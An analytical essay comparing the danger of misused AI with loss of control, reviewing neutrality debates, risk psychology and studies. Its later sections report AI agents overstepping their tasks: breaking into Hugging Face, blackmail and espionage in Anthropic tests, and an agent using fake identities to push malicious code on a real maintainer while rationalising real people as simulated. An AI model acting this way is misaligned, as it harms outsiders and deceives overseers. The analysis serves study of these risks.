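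The last mistake is to imagine superintelligence without considering how it would be developed. Johnson and Verdicchio's advice is to "follow the humans". At every step, people would have to decide what to fund, build and connect, so computation alone does not make superintelligence inevitable.

Johnson and Verdicchio make a sound point about inevitability, but their question about the knife has become easier to answer. Companies now routinely give AI agents web browsers and the ability to run code, because agents without tools are much less useful. Johnson and Verdicchio also accept that "inadequately bounded" AI can go out of control, and that switching it off will become more disruptive as people come to depend on it. They therefore agree with many of the people they criticise that control could fail. They disagree about whom to hold responsible, but engineers would still have to understand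 what went wrong with the technology, whoever was to blame.

The Conversation's *AI isn't what we should be worried about*, from April 2025, makes a similar case through William Gibson's 1984 novel *Neuromancer*. In the novel, a rich family has developed an AI called Wintermute to serve its business empire. The family once hoped to save the world but has become cruel, while Wintermute wants only to be free and, once free, has no wish to rule anyone. The essayist, a scholar of post-humanism, sees the same danger in today's technology owners. Examples include companies that train AI on books without regard to copyright, and police and armies that can watch, imprison or kill people more easily than ever.

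Those harms don't depend on any forecast about superintelligence. But *Neuromancer* is an odd choice of evidence, because Wintermute directs deadly raids to get the tools for its escape. It has no ill will toward humanity, and people die because they are in its way. The physicist Stephen Hawking, whom the essayist quotes, feared this kind of AI, one that is very capable and has the wrong goals but isn't evil.

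### Whether tools are neutral

The claim that only people are dangerous often relies on the value-neutrality thesis, which holds that technology itself is neither good nor bad, though its uses can be either. The linguist Noam Chomsky reportedly compared technology to a hammer, which can build a house or crush a skull. In *Technology and Neutrality*, Heyndels (2023) formulates a strict version of the thesis, that technological artefacts cannot embody moral values. A single possible counterexample would refute this version, so critics can reject it and still accept that hammers are neutral.

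The philosopher Joseph Pitt is the thesis's main defender. His argument has two premises:

1. If an artefact embodies values in any significant sense, people can identify them by examining it.
2. People cannot identify values by examining an artefact.

Pitt concludes that artefacts embody no values, or do so only trivially. In a passage about a road bridge, which Miller quotes in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* (2021), Pitt finds numbers in the plans and bricks in the bridge, and asks of the values, "do they have colors?"

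Miller rejects both premises. He argues that some designs work better because nobody notices their purpose, such as benches with high bars that stop homeless people from lying down. He proposes that an artefact embodies a value if it has a value-laden function, needs certain physical features to perform that function, and has those features for no other good reason. This test is demanding, since the bars on a bench might also help old people stand up. Spikes on a bench would pass more easily. Heyndels adds that Pitt describes artefacts as if they were mere physical objects. Anyone who calls something a hammer is already saying what it is for, and investigators can find out what people made a thing to do.

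Dual use does not show that technology is neutral either. The philosopher Luciano Floridi, writing in OEB Insights, says that nuclear power has both civilian and military uses, but that opposing moral forces do not make it neutral. For AI, *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (2024) sets a useful standard of proof for critics of neutrality. They must show that the design itself gives good reason to expect effects that match a particular value.

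The best-known attack on the idea that technology is neutral is *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, a 1980 essay by the political theorist Langdon Winner (reprinted as Winner, 1986). The essay gives examples against the common-sense view that "people have politics; things do not." The most famous concerns some 200 low bridges over the parkways of Long Island. Winner says that the planner Robert Moses built them low to keep out buses and the poor and black New Yorkers who rode them. Historians dispute this story, as both Heyndels and Miller note, so it is weak evidence.

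Winner has better examples, including Cyrus McCormick II's Chicago factory, where McCormick installed new moulding machines in the 1880s at a cost of about $500,000. The machines made worse castings at a higher cost, and the factory abandoned them after three years. McCormick had installed them to get rid of the skilled workers who had organised a union, and by then he had succeeded. This case fits the view that people are the danger, because an owner deliberately used machines against his workers.

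The mechanical tomato harvester is a much weaker example for the view that we should fear people rather than technology. Each machine cost more than $50,000, so only large farms could use one. California had about 4,000 tomato growers in the early 1960s and about 600 in 1973, and mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs by the late 1970s. Yet two researchers who studied the controversy concluded that the machine's developers had not wanted to concentrate the industry. On that account no one intended the harm, although the research of the university involved had long favoured big farms.

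Winner also makes the stronger claim that some technologies require a certain kind of political order or are at least strongly compatible with one. An atom bomb needs a rigid chain of command, whoever owns it. Solar power suits local control but doesn't require it. AI has features of both. Training a frontier model takes so many chips and so much money that it favours a few large organisations, a concentration Siddarth and colleagues object to. Running a released model takes only a few chips, which favours wide distribution. Neither fact determines who owns the models. But Winner warns that people have the most freedom when they first introduce a technology, before investment and habit fix its form.

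*The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) draws on Winner to conclude that large-scale technologies are never value-neutral, because they change the choices people have. This is a good reason to examine the design of AI as well as the motives of its owners, though it doesn't show that AI is dangerous.

### Goals that nobody chose

McCormick's machines did what he wanted, but a machine that acted on goals nobody chose would raise a different objection to the neutrality thesis, because nobody would simply be using it. In 2017 the philosopher John Danaher wrote that technology would stop being neutral if it developed preferences of its own and acted on them. He thought people were "almost there, but not quite".

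Misalignment can produce something like this without consciousness or malice, as with the agent that ignored the moved coin. HSToday explains that modern AI systems develop their own strategies for reaching an objective and are not programmed in the usual sense. According to Prospect, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project told the New York Times that developers catch their AIs lying when neither the instructions nor the training was meant to make them lie.

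Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, denies that AI has aims of its own. In *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* (Persuasion, July 2026), he says that a superintelligent AI would just sit and wait for instructions. He sees the Hugging Face break-in as obedience. OpenAI had turned off the model's safeguards and told it to pursue advanced attacks, and after the model escaped, it finished its task and reported the results. Kaplan writes that if someone orders an AI to wipe out humanity, that is our fault and not theirs, because "there is no 'them'".

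Kaplan is right that a model with private ambitions would probably not have gone back to its test. But OpenAI wanted to measure the model's abilities, not to have it break into another company. Kaplan calls an AI's departure from its user's intentions a "bug", but misalignment means the same thing, so he has only renamed the problem. A bug in an agent that can hack may also do more harm than one in a word processor, because it may spread to other people's computers before anyone notices. Whether such an agent wants anything is a hard philosophical question, but experiments can test whether it deceives people or resists correction.

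Archer and Suhendra (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, argue that the idea of rogue AI contradicts itself because it requires a system intelligent enough to overpower humanity but too literal-minded to notice when an order has become absurd. Chess engines can be that literal because every situation they meet is a legal position on a board. A truly general intelligence has to cope with a world that upsets its plans, so it would check whether a plan still made sense. Archer and Suhendra argue that language models cannot do this and call them "plot extenders", which continue whatever story their context has begun. On this view, the Hugging Face break-in shows how limited AI still is.

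This objection assumes that a system that understood an order was absurd would also care. People often knowingly harm others for pay or promotion. A system might likewise understand what its developers meant and still do whatever its training had rewarded. An AI also does not have to be general in this demanding sense to be dangerous. If language models cannot question a bad plan, that is a reason to worry about giving them long tasks and powerful tools. Archer and Suhendra agree that today's systems pose risks.

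### Harm without a culprit

People who blame the user and people who blame the machine both tend to look at the last step before the harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest asking instead what would have happened if one person had behaved better. In a clear case of misuse, stopping the criminal prevents the harm, and a more careful engineer might have prevented an accident. But sometimes the danger would be about the same even if one person had acted differently. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare such cases to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set off the slide.

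Their main example is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each country being able to strike back after an attack. AI that analyses surveillance data might help one country find another's missiles and submarines. The second country would then have a reason to strike early in a crisis, before it lost them. A war could start this way without any AI weapon, malfunction or aggressor.

Competition also affects how people design AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote the American defence official Bob Work, who expected his country to build autonomous weapons only if its adversaries built them and gained an advantage from the weapons' speed. An adversary could sincerely take the same position towards the United States.

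"Follow the humans" is incomplete advice in such cases because a company can replace a reckless chief executive, but the next one will face the same investors and rivals. Zwetsloot and Dafoe recommend regulators and liability rules within countries, and shared norms and institutions between them. The international measures are harder to create because no authority stands above governments, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, as evidence that governments can create them.

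Structure can also hide abuse. A reader who mostly agreed with Kaplan's essay in Persuasion replied that an AI that never "wakes up" could still be catastrophic inside an army, police force or border agency. Engineers could say they only built the system, officials that they relied on technical advice, and operators that they followed orders. The structural view makes such excuses easier if people use it carelessly. Uber's engineers worked under pressure, but they still chose to switch off the emergency brake.

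### How fear goes wrong

Fear is fully rational only if it is fitting, proportionate and useful, and it can be one of these without the others. Someone who is terrified of flying has a fitting fear, because plane crashes kill people. But her fear is out of proportion to the odds, and it puts her in greater danger if it leads her to drive across the country instead.

The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues found that people's sense of risk depends heavily on dread, which is strongest for hazards that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic and involuntary. In one comparison, students and members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it twentieth. Loss of control over AI has all the features that produce dread, so people might fear it strongly even if it were very unlikely. But dread isn't always a mistake.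 A hazard that could kill everyone at once is worse than a smaller, more frequent one with the same average yearly death toll, because nobody would be left to recover.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes a related error in *Probability Neglect* (2002). People with strong emotions about an outcome pay too little attention to its likelihood. In his insurance example, a cautious person might reasonably pay $100 to remove a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $900. If she would pay the same to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance, she would be making a mistake, because the risk is a hundred times smaller.

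Probability neglect can also make people ignore a danger altogether. People judge risks partly by how easily they can recall examples, so those on flood plains are much less likely to buy insurance if there has been no recent flood. The share of people with earthquake insurance jumps after an earthquake, then declines as memories fade. Many people remember AI killing millions only from films, so they may worry too much about killer robots and too little about a failure that no film has shown. Sunstein's *Worst-Case Scenarios* treats overreaction and neglect as equally serious problems.

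People who fear other people instead of machines can still misjudge the risk. Sunstein (2003) says in *Terrorism and Probability Neglect* that public fear of terrorism can be far greater than the harm warrants, given how unlikely an attack is. A government that focused only on AI-assisted terrorism could overreact in the same way.

Sunstein makes an exception for cases where nobody can assign a probability. In those cases, it may be sensible to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule called maximin. Some people would apply it to AI and conclude that governments should halt development. But Kaplan suggests that slowing AI might deprive humanity of its best defence against a pandemic or an asteroid. If both choices could end in extinction, people cannot use maximin to choose between them and have to go back to judging which choice is more likely to end that way.

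### An example with expected deaths

One way to compare dangers is to multiply the chance of each by the number of people it would kill. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that somebody uses AI to kill 10,000 people. That is 1,000 expected deaths a year. Now suppose that losing control of AI would kill all 8 billion people alive. This danger also amounts to 1,000 expected deaths a year if its yearly probability is

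1,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 1 in 8 million.

By this measure, anyone who thinks loss of control is more likely than that should consider it the greater danger. The threshold is very low, but it doesn't settle the argument, for two reasons.

First, nobody knows how small the probability of extinction is. A sceptic who puts it at 1 in a billion gets 8 expected deaths a year, while someone who puts it at 1 in 1,000 gets 8 million. Experts' estimates differ enormously, and there are no past cases to check them against. Anyone can also attach 8 billion deaths to a far-fetched story and demand action. The AI researcher Andrew Ng writes in *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, a 2023 letter in The Batch, that he can't prove AI won't cause extinction, but he also can't prove that radio waves from Earth won't lead aliens to find us and wipe us out.

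Ng is right that a bare possibility is not enough. Unlike hostile aliens, though, AI systems are available to study, and researchers can test whether they deceive their developers or resist being shut down. Ng needs to give reasons for thinking extinction very unlikely, not prove it impossible. To rank it below the misuse in this example, he would need reasons to put its probability below 1 in 8 million a year.

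The second problem is that a government can only buy measures that reduce a danger, not eliminate it. The table compares hypothetical measures that all cost the same.

| Measure | Yearly danger before | Reduction | Expected deaths avoided each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening DNA orders | 10% chance of 10,000 deaths | One half | 500 |
| Research on control | 1 in 8 million chance of 8 billion deaths | One tenth | 100 |
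| Research on control | 1 in 80,000 chance of 8 billion deaths | One tenth | 10,000 |
| Research on control that barely works | 1 in 80,000 chance of 8 billion deaths | One thousandth | 100 |

In the last row, loss of control is a hundred times as dangerous as misuse, yet the government would still save more lives by screening DNA orders than by funding the research. In the third row, the research is far better value. Someone who also counts the future generations that extinction would prevent will give the research more weight in every row.

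In the example, misuse does limited harm and loss of control is a total disaster, but either could be large or small. Someone could use AI to design a disease that killed billions, while the agents that broke into Hugging Face killed nobody. The numbers therefore compare a frequent, limited disaster with a rare, unlimited one, rather than people with machines in general.

Experience is a poor guide to which danger is greater. If the chance of a misuse disaster is 10% each year, the chance of at least one within ten years is 65%. The chance of losing control over the same period is only about 1 in 800,000 at the lower yearly figure and 1 in 8,000 at the higher one. People would probably see misuse and never see loss of control. If they judged by what they remembered, they would fear misuse more, even if loss of control were a hundred times as dangerous.

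### What the sceptics get right

Ng objects mainly to the effects of fear. He reports that high-school students feel apprehensive about AI after hearing that it might cause extinction, and don't want to contribute to that. He also thinks that fear brings speaking fees to individuals, donations to nonprofits and campaign contributions to politicians, and that large companies that would rather not compete with open-source AI can use it to persuade governments to require licences.

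Some of this is plausible, but it concerns whether fear is useful, not whether the danger is real. The students' remarks are also anecdotes, and Ng's investment fund backs the company that designed their courses. The other side also makes arguments about motive. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens suggests that people like reassuring accounts of AI mainly because they want them to be true, but this doesn't affect the probability of a catastrophe either.

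On the danger itself, Kaplan argues in an essay in Persuasion that intelligence is a set of different skills, not a single quantity on which machines could overtake people. He also expects self-improvement to run into limits. A programmer might cut a browser's page-loading time from ten seconds to one and then to a tenth, but the browser can never load a page before the user asks for it.

Both points are true, but neither is very reassuring. An AI that was better than people at hacking, persuasion and research would be dangerous even if nobody could combine these skills into one score. The browser has a limit too, but it became a hundred times faster before reaching that limit. To be reassured, people would need evidence that AI will reach its limit near human ability.

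Kaplan's strongest argument is that AI could save lives. More than a million people die in road accidents worldwide each year, and he thinks self-driving vehicles could cut the toll by 80 to 90%. He adds that the same AI that could help someone design a virus could also help others design a vaccine. A ban on all advanced AI could indeed lead to many deaths. But Hendrycks's proposed pause would exempt narrow models and leave existing ones in use, so it need not stop self-driving cars. Defending against a virus also takes longer than designing one. Even in the emergency of 2020, Pfizer did not publish the results of its vaccine trial until November.

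Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take AI more seriously and still reject policy that focuses on the technology itself. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they expect organisations, laws and habits to set the pace at which society changes. AI may speed up drug discovery, for instance, but clinical trials would still take years. They say that many AI chief executives and some of the industry's strongest critics share a form of technological determinism, because both groups think superintelligence would remove such obstacles.

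They propose instead a mixture of defences that includes making models safe but centres on resilience, the ability to absorb harm, adapt and recover. Since they expect highly capable models to remain widely available, they do not want to rely on every developer behaving well. This is a strong argument about misuse, because if one model in a thousand lacks safeguards, criminals will look for that one, and better defences work against it too.

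The argument is weaker for a catastrophe nobody could recover from. Resilience might still prevent one, for example by stopping a small failure from spreading, but people can't learn from a disaster that kills them all. The obstacles Kapoor and colleagues describe may also protect society less than they hope. An agent that breaks into a computer doesn't need a hospital to change its procedures or a legislature to pass a law. These obstacles slow people who seek permission much more than they slow an attacker, whether a criminal or a malfunctioning agent.

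### Measures that help against both dangers, and measures that don't

Governments can do a good deal without deciding whether to fear the technology or the people who use it. A laboratory that screens DNA orders can refuse a dangerous sequence whether a terrorist or an AI agent ordered it. When a software company repairs a flaw, it shuts out both criminals and runaway AI agents. Strong security around a model's files makes it harder for spies to steal them and for the model to copy itself elsewhere.

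Backup systems help against both dangers too. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky warn in *Load-Bearing* (2026) that AI is quickly becoming integral to critical infrastructure in the United States and that safeguards are not keeping up. If an electricity company can still run its network without AI, it can switch the AI off after an attack or a malfunction. Having that backup addresses Johnson and Verdicchio's worry that dependence on AI makes switching it off more disruptive.

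Other measures reduce one danger and increase another. An AI that always obeys its operator is easier to control, but it would also obey a dictator or a terrorist. Developers can train it to refuse harmful orders, but it may then also refuse a legitimate order to stop. They can try to train it to accept shutdown and correction regardless, but someone then has to decide who may give those commands.

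Safety tests can also create risks. To find out how much an AI could help a hacker, a developer may have to remove the safeguards that stop it from hacking. OpenAI did this before the Hugging Face break-in, so a test of how people might misuse the technology led to an example of the danger from the technology itself. Isolating the test better would have reduced this risk.

Preventing misuse through surveillance involves a more familiar trade-off. Winner discussed a proposal to fuel nuclear reactors with plutonium, which terrorists might steal. To prevent theft, governments might have subjected workers and ordinary citizens to background checks, wiretaps and informers. The plutonium would have been dangerous because of what people might do with it, but guarding it this way would have given other people more power. Monitoring everyone who uses a capable AI model could have the same effect.

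The hardest choice is whether to keep powerful AI in a few hands. If only five companies develop it, inspectors have fewer buildings to visit, thieves have fewer targets, and governments can more easily negotiate a pause. But the people who control those companies gain enormous power, and a flaw in one model may affect millions of users at once. Releasing models openly spreads the power and lets outsiders study the models, but nobody can recall one that turns out to be dangerous. People tend to prefer concentration if they mainly fear terrorists, and openness if they mainly fear governments and monopolies.

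Governments could resolve part of this conflict by deciding separately where AI is kept and who has authority over it. Plan A would put chips in audited data centres but give rival governments the right to inspect them. A country could also let a few companies train the largest models while giving courts, legislators and outside evaluators the power to stop them. That would limit what criminals could get without leaving the decisions to the owners, as long as the inspectors stayed independent of the companies.

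## Experiments on harmful behaviour by AI and on help to human attackers

How much a government should spend on each danger depends partly on things researchers can test. They can give an AI system a difficult task and see whether it harms people without being told to. This bears on what Bengio and colleagues call propensity, one of their three conditions for loss of control. To study misuse, researchers can give some volunteers AI and others only the internet, and compare how well the two groups do tasks that a human attacker would need to do.

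### Harm that no user asked for

In 2025 Anthropic tested whether AI agents would turn against the companies they worked for. It gave models from several developers a goal, considerable autonomy and an obstacle. Models from every major developer in the test were sometimes willing to resort to acts such as blackmail and corporate espionage, and in extreme scenarios to take actions that could lead to someone's death. Anthropic called this "agentic misalignment" and compared the models to a trusted employee who starts to work against the company (quoted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, 2026). It attributed the behaviour to deliberate reasoning rather than confusion.

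Anthropic invented these situations. In the blackmail test, for example, the model faced an imminent event that it could try to prevent. The results showed that models could behave this way, but not how often they would in ordinary work. At the time, Anthropic knew of no such case in real use.

In July 2026, an AI agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, to which outsiders can propose changes, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. The test was a hacking challenge in which agents had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. They had access to the real internet so that they could download tools, and AISI had turned off the filters that normally block hacking. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agent, which ran Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, created fake online identities and used them to press the project's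 maintainer to accept the code. A human maintainer spotted the code and refused it, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

The institute ran the challenge 122 times with seven models, and agents went beyond their task in 10 runs. Nine of these were among Mythos 5's 43 runs, a count that also appears in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The tenth was among the 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models stayed within their task in all 44 of their runs.

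Mythos 5 misbehaved in 21% of its runs, but the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. The conditions were also unusual. In some runs, errors in the institute's instructions made the challenge seem impossible to solve within the rules, and the institute had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. However, some agents broke the rules even when they had the information to solve the challenge properly.

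Kaplan's view of the Hugging Face break-in as obedience partly fits this case too, since the agent was still trying to finish its task. But obedience would be a weak excuse for an employee who deceived a stranger to finish an assignment.

### Calling an attack harmful and continuing anyway

One possible excuse for Mythos 5 is that it mistook the maintainer for a character in the exercise. In its written reasoning, it often called the people it was targeting "personas". *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the incident in a simulation with no internet connection to test whether this mistake caused the attack.

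During a long task, an agent periodically replaces the record of its work with a shorter summary and continues from it. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted the malicious code and removed passages that misleadingly described real people as simulated. They then inserted as many as 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, or that the agent was on the real internet. They let the agent continue from each version 25 times, and separately asked it whether an attack would harm a real person and whether the rules allowed one.

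Once the summary contained about four of the 16 added statements, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the rules, but its behaviour did not change. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in every run.

An explicit prohibition worked far better than information alone. When the researchers also added a section telling the agent not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs (12%). This suggests that the institute could have prevented much of the trouble in July by stating the limits clearly. But 12% is still a high rate for ignoring such an order. At that rate, the chance of at least one attack in ten runs is 72% (1 − 0.88^10). The sample is small, and the true rate could plausibly be from about 4% to 30%. The order was also in the agent's summary. Developers and users would normally put it in their own instructions, where a model might give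 it more weight.

These replays all start with an agent that is about to attack, so they measure only whether it stops. Even so, they are evidence against Archer and Suhendra's idea that language models cannot check whether a plan still makes sense. When asked, Mythos 5 could reach the right answer from the same summary, but it may not have considered the question while it was working. Depending on the model, agents wrote about possible harm to real people in only 11 to 57% of the runs in which they attacked.

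When Mythos 5 did argue that the maintainer was simulated, its arguments were often bad. The most common was that the project contained a file for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use one. In some answers it cited the year 2026 as evidence that its surroundings were artificial, even though Anthropic had released it in June 2026. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 types of invalid argument, and all of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was not real, whereas random mistakes would sometimes have supported the opposite conclusion. Mythos 5 made these mistakes more often than less capable Anthropic models, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them.

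The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish the task. They had no information about the training, so this explanation is a hypothesis. They also relied heavily on what the models wrote, which may not reflect how the models reached their decisions.

Like Mythos 5, five of the six other models in the main comparison also often continued while calling the attack harmful. The sixth, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, never attacked. The result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, three models, all from Anthropic, gave answers that clearly did not match their behaviour.

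### Eight models in a hundred scenarios

A single incident may be a fluke, however often researchers replay it, so Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges. Each challenge had a permitted target and people outside the exercise whom the agent could attack instead. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

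| Model | Developer | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason the model gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 300 | 32% | Harmful or against the rules |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 500 | 7% | Harmful or against the rules |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 1% | Harmful or against the rules |
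| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 300 | 0.3% | Harmful or against the rules |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 300 | 0% | Harmful or against the rules |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Neither Opus 5.5 nor GPT-5.5 attacked, but their reasons differed. Opus 5.5 mostly held back because an attack would be wrong, while GPT-5.5 mostly wrote that it would not work. A more capable model that reasoned the same way as GPT-5.5 might attack, and OpenAI's later models did. The figure for Opus 4.8 is probably too low, because in 153 of its 200 runs it reached the limit on how much text it could handle before the run was due to end.

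A result of zero also doesn't prove that a model never attacks. If Opus 5.5 attacked in 1% of such runs, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no attacks in 300 independent runs. These runs covered 100 scenarios three times each, so they weren't fully independent, and the true rate could be a little higher than 1%.

### Why newer models attacked less, and whether they did

Anthropic's newer models attacked much less often than Mythos 5, but the attack rate for OpenAI's models rose from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. So newer models are not always safer, and even Anthropic's improvement has two possible explanations.

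The later Anthropic models may have attacked less often than Mythos 5 because Anthropic trained them better, or because they are better at noticing when someone is testing them. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of its runs. The later models did so much more often, and models that suspect a test of this kind generally don't attack. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about which explanation is right. Both may be partly right, and separating them would require tests that the models cannot recognise.

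A model's suspicion that a test isn't real can also make it look more harmful than it is. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated. It may have attacked because it thought nobody could get hurt, and if so, 32% is too high an estimate of how often it would attack on the real internet.

Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless recommend counting such attacks as evidence of a problem. I think they are right, because a model that holds back only when it believes its victims are real is dangerous if it so readily mistakes real people for simulated ones. In July Mythos 5 also wrote that its target was simulated, when the target was real. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that its models showed signs of believing they were in a simulation in 0.76% of the company's internal traffic, although that work was real.

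Serious cases still seem to be rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts from the company's tests and training. The search found four incidents in which Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Dividing four by 481 million would not give the risk, because most of the other agents may have had no opportunity to gain such access. Only 9.2 million of the transcripts showed enough signs of internet access for a closer look, and all four incidents happened in hacking tests that someone had connected to the internet by mistake.

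### Beginners in a biology laboratory

Uplift is the extra ability to do harm that a person gains from AI, compared with the other tools available. Researchers also use the word for harmless gains, and according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), it usually means any change in what people can do that is caused by having AI. If a share *p*₁ of people succeed with AI and a share *p*₀ succeed without it, the relative uplift is *p*₁/*p*₀, which equals 1 when AI makes no difference.

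The early trials tested planning and found little benefit from AI. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, describes an OpenAI study of 100 people in which GPT-4 gave at most a slight, statistically insignificant improvement in accuracy on questions about creating biological threats. The research organisation RAND likewise found no significant difference between attack plans that people wrote with and without a language model. But an attacker has to do more than plan, and neither study tested laboratory work.

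Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned them to work in a real laboratory with AI and the internet or with the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the volunteers had 39 four-hour sessions to work on five tasks, three of which stood in for the core steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received no training beyond basic safety. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI without the usual safety filters. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

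Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI either cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

The interval is so wide because hardly anyone succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial therefore doesn't support the idea that mid-2025 AI could turn a beginner into a virologist in eight weeks, but it can't rule out a smaller benefit that would still matter.

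Some results suggested such a benefit. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the stage. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

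Between the second week and the eighth, volunteers without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those with AI became less convinced that it was helping. Both groups rated YouTube more useful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone. Expert and skilled amateur forecasters had also overrated AI, predicting success rates of 27% with it and 12% without.

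### Beginners at a computer

AI helped much more when all the work was done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave 57 beginners difficult problems from eight sets of biology questions and computer tasks relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts without AI on three of the four sets that had expert scores.

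Some of these results deserve less weight. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. Ten people did all the multiple-choice and written tasks, alternating between working with and without AI, and some of the volunteers already had experience in testing language models. Everyone knew which group they were in. None of these problems seems big enough to explain away a fourfold difference in correct answers, but that difference doesn't mean that people with AI are four times as likely to make a weapon.

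The models often did better alone than the beginners using them. People were evidently not using AI as effectively as they could, so it could help them more as they learn to use it, even if the models do not improve. Nearly 90% of participants said they had little trouble getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

The two trials used models from the same period, so the kind of work probably explains much of the difference between their results. The volunteers in the laboratory had to find their own methods as well as carry them out, so that trial already included any help AI gave with planning. Planning was apparently not their main obstacle, which suggests that good AI-written plans may not give much advantage to a criminal with poor practical skills.

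A trained technician already knows how to handle cells and may lack only specialist knowledge, which is where AI helped most. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university biology may gain more than beginners because they can ask sharper questions and recognise bad answers. Studying beginners makes sense if the worry is that AI will greatly increase the number of possible attackers, but neither trial shows how much AI would help a small group with some training.

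Uplift trials use volunteers paid by the hour, so they also can't measure how many more people would attempt something harmful because of AI. Suppose 100 people would try without AI and one would succeed. If AI made each of them 1.42 times as likely to succeed, there would be 1.42 successes on average. If AI also made the task look easy enough that another 100 people tried, with the same chance of success, there would be 2.84.

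### Hacking needs no hands

What AI can do alone matters more in cybersecurity than in biology, because a cyberattack requires no manual skill and an attacker can pass the whole job to an AI agent. In several findings from 2026, AISI reports that the length of the hacking tasks models can complete alone has been doubling every few months, and that the pace of doubling has increased. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks from start to finish.

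The institute also found that recent open-weight models did about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. A criminal who can't get round the safeguards on the best closed model may therefore not have to wait long for a similar one he can download and alter.

These tests are of AI alone, so they don't measure uplift, which requires a comparison group without AI. An experienced hacker might gain little from a model that can only do what he already does, though it could let him attack more targets at once. A beginner might gain a lot, but only if he can direct the agent well enough. The biology volunteers had trouble getting the best from AI, which is a reason to doubt that every beginner can.

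As agents improve, it also gets harder to separate the help they give attackers from the harm they do on their own. If a criminal gives an agent a target and the agent chooses to attack an uninvolved company to reach it, the criminal has misused the agent, but the agent has also done something he didn't ask for.

### Choosing between the two fears

The 60% for Mythos 5 and the 5% for beginners in the laboratory do not show that AI is the greater danger, because they measure different things. The 60% is the share of runs in which an agent attempted an attack, in scenarios that researchers designed to offer the opportunity. The 5% is the share of volunteers who completed some difficult but legitimate tasks. Neither figure is the probability of a disaster, and neither could be used in the expected-death calculations that would settle how to divide a budget.

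After July 2026 it is hard to maintain that AI does only the harm that people direct it to do. But Johnson and Verdicchio's advice to "follow the humans" still leads to many people, including the staff who left the internet connection open, turned off the filters and set some tasks that seemed impossible. The agents also didn't show the independent ambitions that Andreessen denies AI has. They attacked strangers because that looked like a way to finish the job. This is reassuring about hostile machines but less so about ordinary use, because people give agents difficult jobs all the time.

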